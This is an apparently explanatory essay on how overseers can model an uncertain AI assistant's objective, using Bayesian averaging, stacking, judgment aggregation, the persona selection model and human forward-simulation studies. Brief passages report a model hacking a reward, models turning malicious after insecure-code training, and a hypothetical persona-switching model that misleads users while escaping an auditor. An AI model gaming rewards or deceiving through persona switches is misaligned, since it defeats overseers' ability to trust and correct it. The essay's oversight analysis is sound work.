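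*A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reproduces the results of a test that used half the data to fit the models and the other half to score them. The average scored 217.1 on a version of the log score where lower is better. A model from stepwise selection, which drops variables one at a time, scored 220.7, and the most probable single model scored 221.6. The test half contained about 61 deaths, so the gap of 3.6 between the average and the stepwise model works out to about 6% more probability per death.

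In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance* (1996), Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky thought the gains in their examples were large enough that they could be clinically useful. David Draper was less impressed in a comment printed with *Bayesian model averaging*, the 1999 tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues. He added error bars to the death rates among patients whom each method had called high-risk: 81% ± 5% for the average, 75% ± 6% for the stepwise model and 72% ± 6% for the most probable model. He called this "hardly a rousing victory". He thought that repeating the random split many times would probably show a difference that was statistically significant but not large in practical terms.

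Draper also suggested that the gain should be larger when observations are scarce relative to the number of predictors under consideration. Searching through many models does more damage when there is little data. An overseer with a long list of objectives and a handful of revealing test cases is in that position.

Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, ran a much broader test. They simulated data with 100 variables, of which 15 mattered, and compared the average with ten ways of selecting a single model. They repeated this on 50 simulated datasets for each combination of sample size (100, 200 or 400) and correlation between variables, then scored the forecasts on 1,000 fresh cases. No selection method beat the average in mean performance. At the smallest sample size, several popular methods, including cross-validation, picked models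 that had looked good by luck and predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse.

The simulation gave averaging an advantage, because the model that generated the data was among the candidates. But the average also did better on five real datasets, ranging from crime rates in 1,992 communities to gene data from 54 ovarian cancer samples with 1,536 variables each. Kaplan and Lee (2018) found that averaging predicted outcomes in large educational assessments better than any submodel, measured by log score and by how often the prediction intervals contained the true value.

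Piironen and Vehtari's results are partly encouraging for an overseer who wants one model. The best way to get one was to start from the average and look for a simpler model that gave nearly the same predictions. Even with 100 observations, models with about 10 to 15 variables came very close to the average.

These comparisons are all between averaging and choosing one model. Bayesian averaging does less well against other ways of combining models, and Clarke and Yao report that its predictions are often worse in practice.

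### Correlated hypotheses and badly chosen priors

By the squared-error identity, the gain from averaging equals the weighted variance of the predictions, so a long list of hypotheses may add little if their predictions are similar. For example, if three hypotheses with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 predict grant rates of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.43, the gain is less than 0.0002.

Correlated errors limit the gain in a similar way. Suppose *n* unbiased forecasts each have error variance *s*², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The equally weighted average has error variance

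$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts removes 18% of the variance, and averaging a million removes 20%. Language models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, as do reward predictors fitted to the same comparisons, so averaging ten of them could be little better than using one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, even averaging over a whole posterior didn't stop a model from hacking the first-round reward.

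Near-duplicates on the list also distort the weights. Suppose an overseer starts with equal weights on the three refund hypotheses, then adds "avoid complaints", which predicts the same 0.9 as "please the customer". With equal weights on all four, the forecast rises from 0.52 to 0.61, although the overseer has learned nothing about the assistant. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, where the averaged forecasts got worse with each added copy of one inaccurate model.

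The prior on a hypothesis's unknown parameters can distort the weights even more. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter whose value is probably between −1 and 1. An analyst who wants to be neutral gives it a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10, though 100 or 1,000 would look just as neutral. The choice makes almost no difference to inferences within the model. But the marginal likelihood averages over the whole prior, and a prior ten times as wide puts about a tenth as much probability on the values that fit. Widening the scale from 10 to 1,000 therefore cuts the model's weight relative to its rivals by a factor of about 100.

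An overseer could accidentally do this by describing one candidate objective more vaguely than the others. Readers can't always check published work for such problems, either. Fragoso and Louzada Neto reviewed 587 articles that used Bayesian averaging and found that a number of authors neither stated their priors over models nor gave a reference for them.

### Why the weights drift toward one hypothesis

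More data eventually turns the average into a single hypothesis. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the log odds after *n* independent observations are a running sum:

$$\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \ln\frac{P(H_i)}{P(H_j)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)}.$$

If the outcomes follow a distribution *r*, the terms of the sum have an average value of *D(r ‖ pⱼ)* − *D(r ‖ pᵢ)*. The log odds then grow roughly in proportion to *n*, so the odds grow exponentially in favor of whichever hypothesis is closer to *r* in Kullback-Leibler divergence. An overseer would want this if the closest hypothesis were true, but as King warned, that hypothesis takes nearly all the weight even if it is false.

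Suppose the assistant pays anyone who mentions a lawyer, and 30% of out-of-policy customers do. After 50 out-of-policy requests and 15 grants, the odds favor the fast-closing hypothesis over the policy hypothesis by about 440 to 1, and the customer hypothesis has almost no weight left. This evidence has made the averaged forecast worse, moving it from 0.415 to 0.60 when the true rate is 0.30.

Yao and colleagues give a similar example with numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on 3.4. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width, centered on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging moves all its weight to the model centered on 3. By the formula above, the odds favoring that model over the one centered on 4 typically reach about 22,000 to 1 after 100 observations, even though 3.4 is almost halfway between 3 and 4.

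This also helps reconcile the evidence on averaging. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues generated data that depended on 15 variables and gave each candidate model only one of them. Bayesian averaging predicted better than selecting a single model, as Piironen and Vehtari had found, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

### Choosing weights by held-out performance

Stacking chooses the weights in a different way, by asking which combination would have predicted best. Yao and colleagues extended it from single-number predictions to whole probability distributions. The analyst fits each model to all the observations but one, records the probability it gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation. The stacking weights are the ones that maximize the combined log score:

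$$\max_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_t \mid y_{-t}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Here $y_{-t}$ means all the observations except number *t*. The weights don't have to concentrate on one model as data accumulates, since a combination can remain the best predictor. In theory, adding copies of a model already on the list doesn't change the combined prediction. Stacking is also much less sensitive to wide priors, because it scores each model after fitting.

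Yao and colleagues found that stacking did better than the six other methods they tried in the simulation with one variable per model. It also beat Bayesian averaging in the bell-curve example, except with very small samples. Stacking can be unstable when data are scarce. The researchers used a shortcut to avoid refitting every model for every observation, and found it unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. An overseer with three or four revealing incidents would have little basis for choosing weights by stacking.

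Stacking can't make up for every bad list. As Yoo (2018) emphasizes in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, and Yao and colleagues also acknowledge, a weighted sum of distributions can't reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way, such as by adding random quantities together. It can't even reproduce the bell curve centered on 3.4, because a mixture of the curves centered on 3 and 4 can have the right mean but is slightly too wide.

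For the refund assistant that responds to lawyers, stacking could give the policy hypothesis a weight of 0.55 and the fast-closing hypothesis 0.45. The combined forecast would be 0.30, which is correct and better than any of the three hypotheses' own forecasts. But weights of 0.71 on the policy hypothesis and 0.29 on the customer hypothesis give the same forecast. Stacking weights are not probabilities that a hypothesis is true, so they will mislead an overseer who reads them as evidence about the assistant's objective.

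The forecast of 0.30 is also the same for every customer, whether or not they mention a lawyer. A mixture of experts avoids this by training several models together with a gate that sets how much weight each one gets on a particular input. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2025) compared such mixtures with Bayesian averaging on noisy data from polynomial curves, using straight-line models for both. The mixtures matched or beat the Bayesian average on held-out data, and the gap was largest when the curves were complicated and the mixture had many experts.

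The comparison is stronger evidence against the list of hypotheses than against averaging them. An average of straight lines with fixed weights is another straight line, so no amount of data would have let the Bayesian method follow a curve. Rushing points out that the method's optimality guarantees hold only within a fixed class of models. Many large language models contain mixtures of experts, but those experts are parts of one network that learned together, so their success is weak evidence that averaging several finished models would help. Rushing argues that a mixture of experts constructs new hypotheses as well as weighing them. For the refund assistant, the gate would have to learn that the word "lawyer" matters, which is missing from the overseer's list.

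## Look for behavior that no single hypothesis explains

A forecast of 0.30 for the refund assistant can be correct even if every hypothesis behind it is wrong. This may not matter to an overseer who only wants a forecast, but it matters more when the overseer uses the average to choose an action or when someone asks for the reason behind a decision. In those cases, how much it matters depends on what the overseer averaged.

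### Averaging actions, payoffs and coefficients

Suppose a car is heading for a tree. Under one hypothesis about the road, it should steer 20 degrees left, and under an equally likely one, 20 degrees right. Averaging the two actions would send the car straight into the tree.

The trouble is that averaging the angles never compares the resulting action with either hypothesis. Straight ahead is the worst option under both. Averaging actions is safe when the payoffs are concave, which means that the payoff of an in-between action is never below the line joining the payoffs on either side. Write $a_j$ for the best action under hypothesis *j* and $U_i(a)$ for the payoff of action *a* if hypothesis *i* is true. Concavity then guarantees

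$$U_i\Big(\sum_j w_j a_j\Big) \ge \sum_j w_j\,U_i(a_j),$$

so the mean action does at least as well, whichever hypothesis is true, as picking one of the hypotheses' actions at random. Setting a thermostat between two people's preferred temperatures probably meets this condition, but steering around a tree doesn't. The $40 refund met it only because the assistant was minimizing squared error. In a real shop, $40 might break the policy and still lose the customer.

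Averaging payoffs, by contrast, means rating every available action under every hypothesis before choosing an action. Here are three actions and two equally likely goals.

| Action | Payoff under goal 1 | Payoff under goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The third action is the best on average, although it isn't the best under either goal. If goal 1 has probability *w*, the averages are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 8, so the third action has the highest average whenever *w* is between 0.2 and 0.8. Its payoff is also never more than 2 below the best possible.

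Philosophers know this pattern from an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A would relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe drug A, even though she knows for certain that it isn't the best drug. In the miners puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010, ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts as floodwater rises, and the rescuers don't know which shaft. They have enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. With even odds, the rescuers should block neither, which is sure to be worse than blocking the right shaft.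 (Averaging Jill's actions instead of her payoffs would mean giving half a dose of B and half a dose of C.)

An observer who assumed that Jill knew which drug was the cure couldn't explain her prescription, and might decide that she likes half measures. Telling her which drug is the cure would test this, because she would switch to it if she had only been hedging. An overseer can run the same test on an assistant that pays $40 on day 45 by telling it plainly that the shop wants its policy applied strictly. If the assistant was hedging between two readings, it should now pay nothing, but if it simply tends to choose a middle amount, it will probably keep paying $40.

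When an agent averages payoffs, the scale of each reward also affects its choice, although an overseer predicting an agent with a single goal can ignore scale. If the goal 1 payoffs in the table are multiplied by five, the averages become 25, 5 and 24, and the first action has the highest average. Averaged rewards can also contain errors that training exploits, as in the first round of *The Alignment Auditor*.

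Coefficients are even harder to average sensibly. Forte, García-Donato and Steel (2016) warn in *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* that the "same" regression coefficient may have different meanings in different models. Suppose an overseer fits two models of how lateness affects refunds. One uses only the number of weeks past the deadline, and the other also includes whether the customer mentions a lawyer. Each extra week makes a customer 10 percentage points more likely to mention a lawyer, and mentioning one raises the chance of a refund by 80 points. Among customers who mention a lawyer, and likewise among those who don't, each extra week lowers the chance of a refund by 2 points.

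The coefficient for a week is then 0.10 × 80 − 2 = 6 points in the first model and −2 points in the second. Both are correct, because the first compares all customers whose requests come a week apart and the second compares only those who are alike about lawyers. With equal weights, the average is 2 points, which is correct for neither comparison. Averaging the two models' forecasts for a particular customer avoids this problem because both are forecasts of the same thing. Forte and colleagues therefore treat prediction as an especially appealing use of averaging. They add that the mean is an unnatural summary of a coefficient, since every model that leaves a variable out sets its coefficient to zero. If half the weight is at zero and the other half is near 6, the mean is about 3, even though hardly any of the models puts the coefficient near that value.

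### A forecast better than any of its parts

Predictions are the safest thing to average, but even an averaged prediction can match none of the hypotheses behind it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) give an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point, a computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws *x* at random between −1 and 1 and sets *y* to random noise around zero. On tails, it sets both *x* and *y* to exactly zero. The task is to predict *y* from *x*. The right curve is a flat line at zero, and about half of the points lie exactly on it.

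The candidates are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, each with its own level of noise. The flat line is among them and starts with a substantial share of the weight. The list's only flaw is that every candidate has the same amount of noise at every *x*, while the real data have no noise at *x* = 0 and a lot elsewhere. As the data came in, the weights moved toward more and more complicated curves, although an overseer would expect them to settle on the flat line, the closest candidate to the truth. After 100 points, the averaged curve still strayed well away from zero.

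The reason lies in how the average gets its log score. A complicated curve that bends toward the noisy points needs only a small noise level to account for them. All such curves also pass close to the point (0, 0), because half of the data are there. The variance of the averaged forecast has two parts, the typical noise of the candidates and the spread of their curves:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma_\theta^2] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta[f_\theta(x)].$$

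The curves agree at zero, so the forecast is rightly very confident there, and it is less confident elsewhere because the curves differ. The noise in the average therefore varies with *x*, as it does in the real data but not in any of the candidates.

Squared error depends only on the averaged curve, so it gives no credit for getting the noise right. For any single candidate, the two ways of scoring go together:

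$$\text{expected log score} = -\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

For a given noise level, a smaller squared error means a better log score. But the formula needs one fixed σ², and the average doesn't have one. The invented numbers in the next table show how the two scores can then diverge. The noise variance is 0.05 on heads, so the best constant level for the flat line is 0.025. The averaged forecast has a variance of 0.0025 at zero and 0.025 elsewhere, and its bent curve adds 0.05 to the squared error away from zero. (For simplicity, the forecast is a bell curve at each *x*. Log scores can be positive here because probability densities can exceed 1.)

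| Forecast | Log score at zero | Log score elsewhere | Mean log score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.93 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.025 |
| Average | 2.08 | −1.07 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The average has the better log score but twice the squared error. The longer 2014 version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports that in the main experiment, which used up to 50 independent variables instead of polynomials, the average's squared error was about three times the best candidate's until there were about 100 observations.

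Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The log score measures how far a forecast could compress the data, and the average compresses them further than the best single candidate does. That should almost never happen if the candidate is true. Suppose hypothesis *i* is true, and divide the probability that the average gave to a whole run of outcomes by the probability that hypothesis *i* gave to it. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1:

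$$\sum_{\text{run}} P_i(\text{run})\,\frac{\bar P(\text{run})}{P_i(\text{run})} \le 1.$$

By Markov's inequality, the chance that the average leads by *K* or more in total log score is then at most $e^{-K}$. In the experiment, the lead passed 30 at about 90 observations. The chance of that is less than one in ten trillion, so the list or the prior had to be wrong.

The shop's overseer can use the same bound to test a committed hypothesis. After three out-of-policy refunds in a row, the average assigns the run a probability of 0.26 and the policy hypothesis assigns it 0.000125, a ratio of about 2,100. If the policy hypothesis were true, the chance of a ratio that large would be at most about 1 in 2,100. However, the average can't assign a whole run a higher probability than all three hypotheses do, because its probability for the run is a weighted average of theirs. Similarly, in the regression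 example, some overfitted curves fit the points already seen better than the flat line does, but nobody could have identified those curves beforehand.

The 2014 version also gives a running measure of how much a forecast owes to mixing:

$$\delta = \ln \bar p(y) - \sum_i w_i \ln p_i(y).$$

This gap is the log score an overseer would expect to lose by drawing one hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and forecasting with it alone instead of averaging. For a refund on day 45, the gap is 0.75. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, under idealized conditions, that someone who believes the list contains the true hypothesis should expect the gap to shrink quickly. If it keeps growing again, that is a sign that the list is missing a hypothesis.

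They illustrate this with two hypotheses that put the chance of an event at 0.2 and 0.8, when the real chance is 0.5, so both are equally wrong. Yet after 100 observations, there is about a 37% chance that the odds favor one of them by a million to one or more. If that happened, an overseer who checked the weights only then would think the question was settled. Over a longer run, the favored hypothesis would keep changing, and δ would jump each time.

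Their repair raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that the weights move more slowly. To choose the power, it scores hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior instead of scoring the average, which removes the reward for mixing. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. They acknowledge in their *Supplementary material* that this repair can't fix some problems with misspecified models. They also designed the data to cause trouble, and with a finite list, ordinary averaging did recover once the sample was large enough. An overseer who cares only about the log score can keep the ordinary average, as the 2014 version recommends, but it is risky to use a forecast that has done well on one score for a job that depends on another.

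### Reasons that nobody holds

Courts have faced a similar problem when they have to give reasons. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
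| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from both. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox. The outcome depends on whether the court counts votes on each issue or on the whole case.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argue that groups in general face this problem. A group has to answer to its members and to outsiders, so it wants its judgments to follow from general principles and to be consistent with one another. A court that found a valid contract and a breach but no liability would have no good explanation for the plaintiff. List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can always avoid such results if it accepts every combination of consistent views and treats all members alike and all propositions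 alike. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this theorem as the first in a long list.

One solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges disagree. List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. A majority accepts each premise (the danger is serious, the device would work, the loss is bearable), but every employee rejects one of them and so votes against the sacrifice. Voting on the premises would commit them to the sacrifice, so the group would have reasons it can defend for a decision that none of its members wants.

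List and Pettit set aside degrees of confidence, but averaging probabilities avoids the paradox at first. If an overseer treats the judges as three equally weighted hypotheses, the averaged probability is 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach, and 1/3 for both. These numbers are consistent because an average of consistent probabilities is always consistent.

The paradox returns if someone turns the probabilities into verdicts. A report that listed whatever was more likely than not would include the contract, the breach and the absence of liability, which can't all be true. List and Pettit mention a remedy that also works for probabilities. If a report makes *k* statements, it should include only those with a probability above (*k* − 1)/*k*. Each statement then has less than a 1/*k* chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is below 1, and they can all be true together.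 A report with ten statements would need more than 90% for each. The court would need more than 2/3 for each of its three statements, and none reaches that threshold, so it could report none of them.

Averaging can also create correlations that are absent from every hypothesis. Under each refund hypothesis, one refund has no effect on the chance of the next. But the average gives two out-of-policy refunds in a row a probability of 0.32, higher than the 0.17 (0.415 × 0.415) it would be if the refunds were independent. The overseer should expect streaks because the first refund is evidence about the assistant's objective, but it would be a mistake to report that granting one refund makes the assistant more generous.

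### When the system is itself a mixture

So far, the assistant has had one fixed objective and only the overseer has been unsure. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as containing a mixture of possible characters. A model first learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters, or personas, by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it further to produce the replies of one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat this training as something like Bayesian updating, in which each reply the model is trained on shifts weight toward the versions of the Assistant that would have given it. The result is a posterior over Assistant personas, not a single persona, and the contents of each conversation shift it again.

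Some of the evidence comes from training with surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to insert security flaws into code when nobody had requested them also expressed a wish to harm people. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the prompts included an explicit request for insecure code. That makes sense if training changes the kind of character the model simulates, because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds wrote that the United States has 38 states, as though it were the nineteenth century.

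Researchers studying GPT-4o also found an internal feature that strongly controlled this broad misbehavior. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the misbehavior seems to draw on something the model learned before it was trained as an assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may overstate the case for their view, since features from that earlier training may be easier to interpret than new ones.

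Many of these results were also known before Marks and colleagues stated the model, so they are less convincing than predictions made in advance would be. A theory about characters can explain many different results after the fact. For example, most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so the theory might also have seemed supported if the trained models had become merely careless.

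Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the personas explain. In one of their tests, a user's message said a coin flip would decide whether the user posed an easy probability problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message, not reply to it. It wrote the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1%. Over many variants, the version without assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences appeared even when the model was writing the user's words. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the model may have preferences of its own, and Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles which. They also expect that much heavier training in the second stage could produce goals that belong to no persona.

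In one of their hypothetical examples, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Bob for questions about the Olympics and Alice for everything else. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice is never asked. The system still misleads its users, but an auditor who looked for a dishonest persona wouldn't find one.

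If the persona selection model is right, any hypothesis that gives the refund assistant a single objective may be false. Suppose each conversation gets a new persona, drawn at random with the overseer's original weights of 50% for following the policy, 30% for pleasing the customer and 20% for closing tickets fast. Out of a thousand out-of-policy requests in separate conversations, the assistant will grant about 415, give or take 30. A budget based on 415 is then right, although it would be wrong if the assistant had the same one of these objectives in every conversation.

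An overseer who kept updating only the three original hypotheses would miss this. As with the customers who mention lawyers, fast closing would soon have nearly all the weight, although only a fifth of the conversations are of that kind. The overseer needs to add the mixture as another hypothesis, which a simple test can help distinguish from the others. If a persona lasts for a whole conversation, two out-of-policy requests will both succeed 32% of the time when they are in the same conversation and 17% of the time when they are in separate ones. With one fixed objective, the two rates would be equal. Real personas probably depend more on the wording of the request than on chance, so the overseer should first keep the wording the same and then vary it deliberately.

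### A matching check

An overseer can look for all of these effects by recording, for each case, the best choice under each hypothesis alone and the choice the averaging procedure makes. The overseer then marks any case where the averaged choice matches none of the others. For amounts of money or steering angles, the overseer should decide beforehand how close counts as a match. The table applies this method to some of the examples above.

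| Case | Best under one hypothesis | Best under the other | Averaged choice | Cost of the averaged choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on day 20 | $100 | $100 | $100 | None |
| Refund on day 45 | $0 | $100 | $40 | $40 too much or $60 too little |
| Jill's patient | Drug B | Drug C | Drug A | An incomplete cure |
| Tree ahead | Left | Right | Straight on | A crash |

In the last three cases, the choice matches neither hypothesis, but only one of these choices is disastrous, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a choice is bad. The last column separates sensible compromises like drug A, which does little harm whichever hypothesis is true, from reckless ones like driving straight on, which is terrible under both. The overseer should record the harmless mismatches as well, because anyone who later asks why Jill chose drug A would get the wrong reason if told about only one hypothesis.

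An overseer can use the same record to check what a system actually does. A payment that matches no hypothesis is a reason to suspect that the system is hedging or that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. Checking cases one at a time isn't enough, though. In the Olympics example, every answer matches either Alice or Bob, so each one would pass. The overseer also has to check whether any one hypothesis matches the whole set of answers. Neither does, because Alice would have known about the 2024 Olympics and Bob couldn't have answered the other questions about events after 2020.

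## Test whether people can predict the system from its form

The matching check uses choices that a computer has already worked out. An overseer also needs to know whether a person could have predicted those choices from a description of the system alone. A forward-simulation test measures this by giving people the description and some inputs and asking them to predict the outputs. The description may be a sentence, a formula, a decision tree or an average of several models, and its form can matter as much as its accuracy.

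### Running a forward-simulation test

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its clerks can predict what the refund assistant will do from the committed hypothesis that it follows the written policy. The overseer gives the clerks that description and a set of practice requests. For each request, a clerk reads the purchase date and the customer's message, predicts whether the assistant will pay, and then learns what it did. In the test phase, the clerks get new requests and no feedback. They predict what the assistant does even when its decision is wrong, so if it paid on day 45, the correct answer is "pays".

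The overseer has to choose the test cases carefully because the assistant grants nearly all ordinary requests, and a clerk who always answered "pays" would score close to 100% without reading the description. If the assistant paid in half of the test cases, that clerk would score 50%. The overseer also needs a second group of clerks who get the practice requests but no description, because people can work out a lot from examples and common sense.

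For yes-or-no outputs, the score is the share of correct predictions. With 20 test requests and a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, a person who guesses gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time. A single clerk therefore needs about 15 correct answers to show that they are doing better than guessing. For numerical outputs, the simulation error is the distance between the system's output and the person's prediction.

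### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. One version used two features, bathrooms (at $350,000 each) and floor area (at $1,000 per square foot). The other added six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients (the clear models) and others saw only the predictions (the opaque models).

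Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight facts about each. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions of the model gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups on those apartments therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split into five groups, four with different models and one with no model. They practiced on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Before giving each of these estimates, people with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction. As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the clear two-feature model. But the clear eight-feature model was the hardest of the four to predict, so people who saw its eight coefficients did worse than people whose model showed no coefficients.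 The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in the second experiment.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people rely on it more. Their price estimates differed from the model's by about as much with the clear two-feature model as with the opaque eight-feature one. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's answer.

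The last apartment, which the researchers invented to make the model fail, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model overpriced it because they add $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there are. People who saw a clear model made estimates closer to its inflated price than people who saw an opaque one. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with clear models again made worse estimates than people with opaque ones, and people with no model made the best estimates.

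The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model, then revised their estimates. This time the clear models did no harm. One possible reason is that people noticed the odd layouts before the coefficients could distract them. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen, whereas in the third they saw their own first estimate.

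The fourth experiment tested whether distraction was the cause. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess what the model would predict, so participants could not anchor on that guess. Half of the 800 participants saw a red message above each odd apartment that pointed out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people with the opaque model did. People who saw the message moved further from those prices, and the clear and opaque groups no longer differed significantly. This supports the idea that the coefficients had distracted people.

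The message depended on the researchers knowing which apartments were odd. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. The shop could easily flag every request after day 30, but an overseer who had never thought of lawyers would have no reason to flag a message that mentions one. How well people simulate a model can differ from how well they catch its mistakes, so an overseer choosing between descriptions needs to measure both.

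### How the steps add up

Slack and colleagues tested whether people could carry out a model's calculation themselves. They trained decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks on artificial data with two to five features. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and participants worked through it on a form with a blank for each multiplication. They used the same kind of form for the networks, with one page per layer. After working out the model's output for one input, participants had to say what the output would be if one feature changed slightly, this time without the blanks. The table shows how many of the 930 people who passed the checks were right. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and about 25% in the third.

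| Model | First input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The networks had only three hidden nodes, yet on the changed input people did no better than chance. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needed for a given input. Following a path five levels down one of their trees took 17 operations, and ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy also fell clearly on the trees, but the other two kinds of model showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts varied less. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No other model took that many, so the cause could have been either the number of operations or the type of model.

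*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Participants used them to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Longer lists slowed people by up to about 10 seconds per question, and newly defined concepts slowed them by up to about 20, but neither significantly affected accuracy. However, the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. They also analyzed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions.

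Complexity may therefore slow people down in one setting and make them less accurate in another. An overseer can spare 20 seconds per decision when reviewing ten a day, but not when reviewing thousands. Lage and colleagues also found that people were about 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring condition had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. A clerk might be quicker with "more than 30 days after purchase" than with "out-of-policy".

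### Recent studies with people

People sometimes predict a system better from rules and sometimes from weights. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some learned from a decision tree that approximated the network and others from a list of weights. The researchers hid the explanation on half the trials. With the explanation visible, people classified mushrooms correctly 79% of the time using the tree and 66% using the weights. With it hidden, those who had learned from the tree classified wines correctly 64% of the time, compared with 72% for those who had learned from the weights.

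Rawshan and colleagues think that the mushroom data suited a tree because the relationships were less linear, and that people remember weights more easily than rules. A clerk who works from memory may therefore need a different description from one who can read it on a screen. Using six weights instead of three, or adding a level to the tree, had no significant effect. As in Lage and colleagues' study, all the participants had passed a comprehension test, which 300 other people had failed.

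In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be to help people predict an AI's decisions. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a colored highlight marked where to look. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. After 20 practice trials, people with a perfectly placed highlight correctly predicted 69% of the AI's decisions. The other groups scored 62%, 54% and 53%, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody with 70% overlap or less scored above 75%.

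Even with perfect highlights, many people stayed near chance while others did very well. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could say afterward that the AI was looking for peaks and valleys, and some who predicted well named the wrong pattern. Baer and colleagues therefore treat predicting the decisions and stating the rule as separate abilities. An overseer should ask for both, since a clerk who predicts well from the wrong rule may fail on a new kind of request. (Explanations that language models give of their own answers need a different test, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation for them.)

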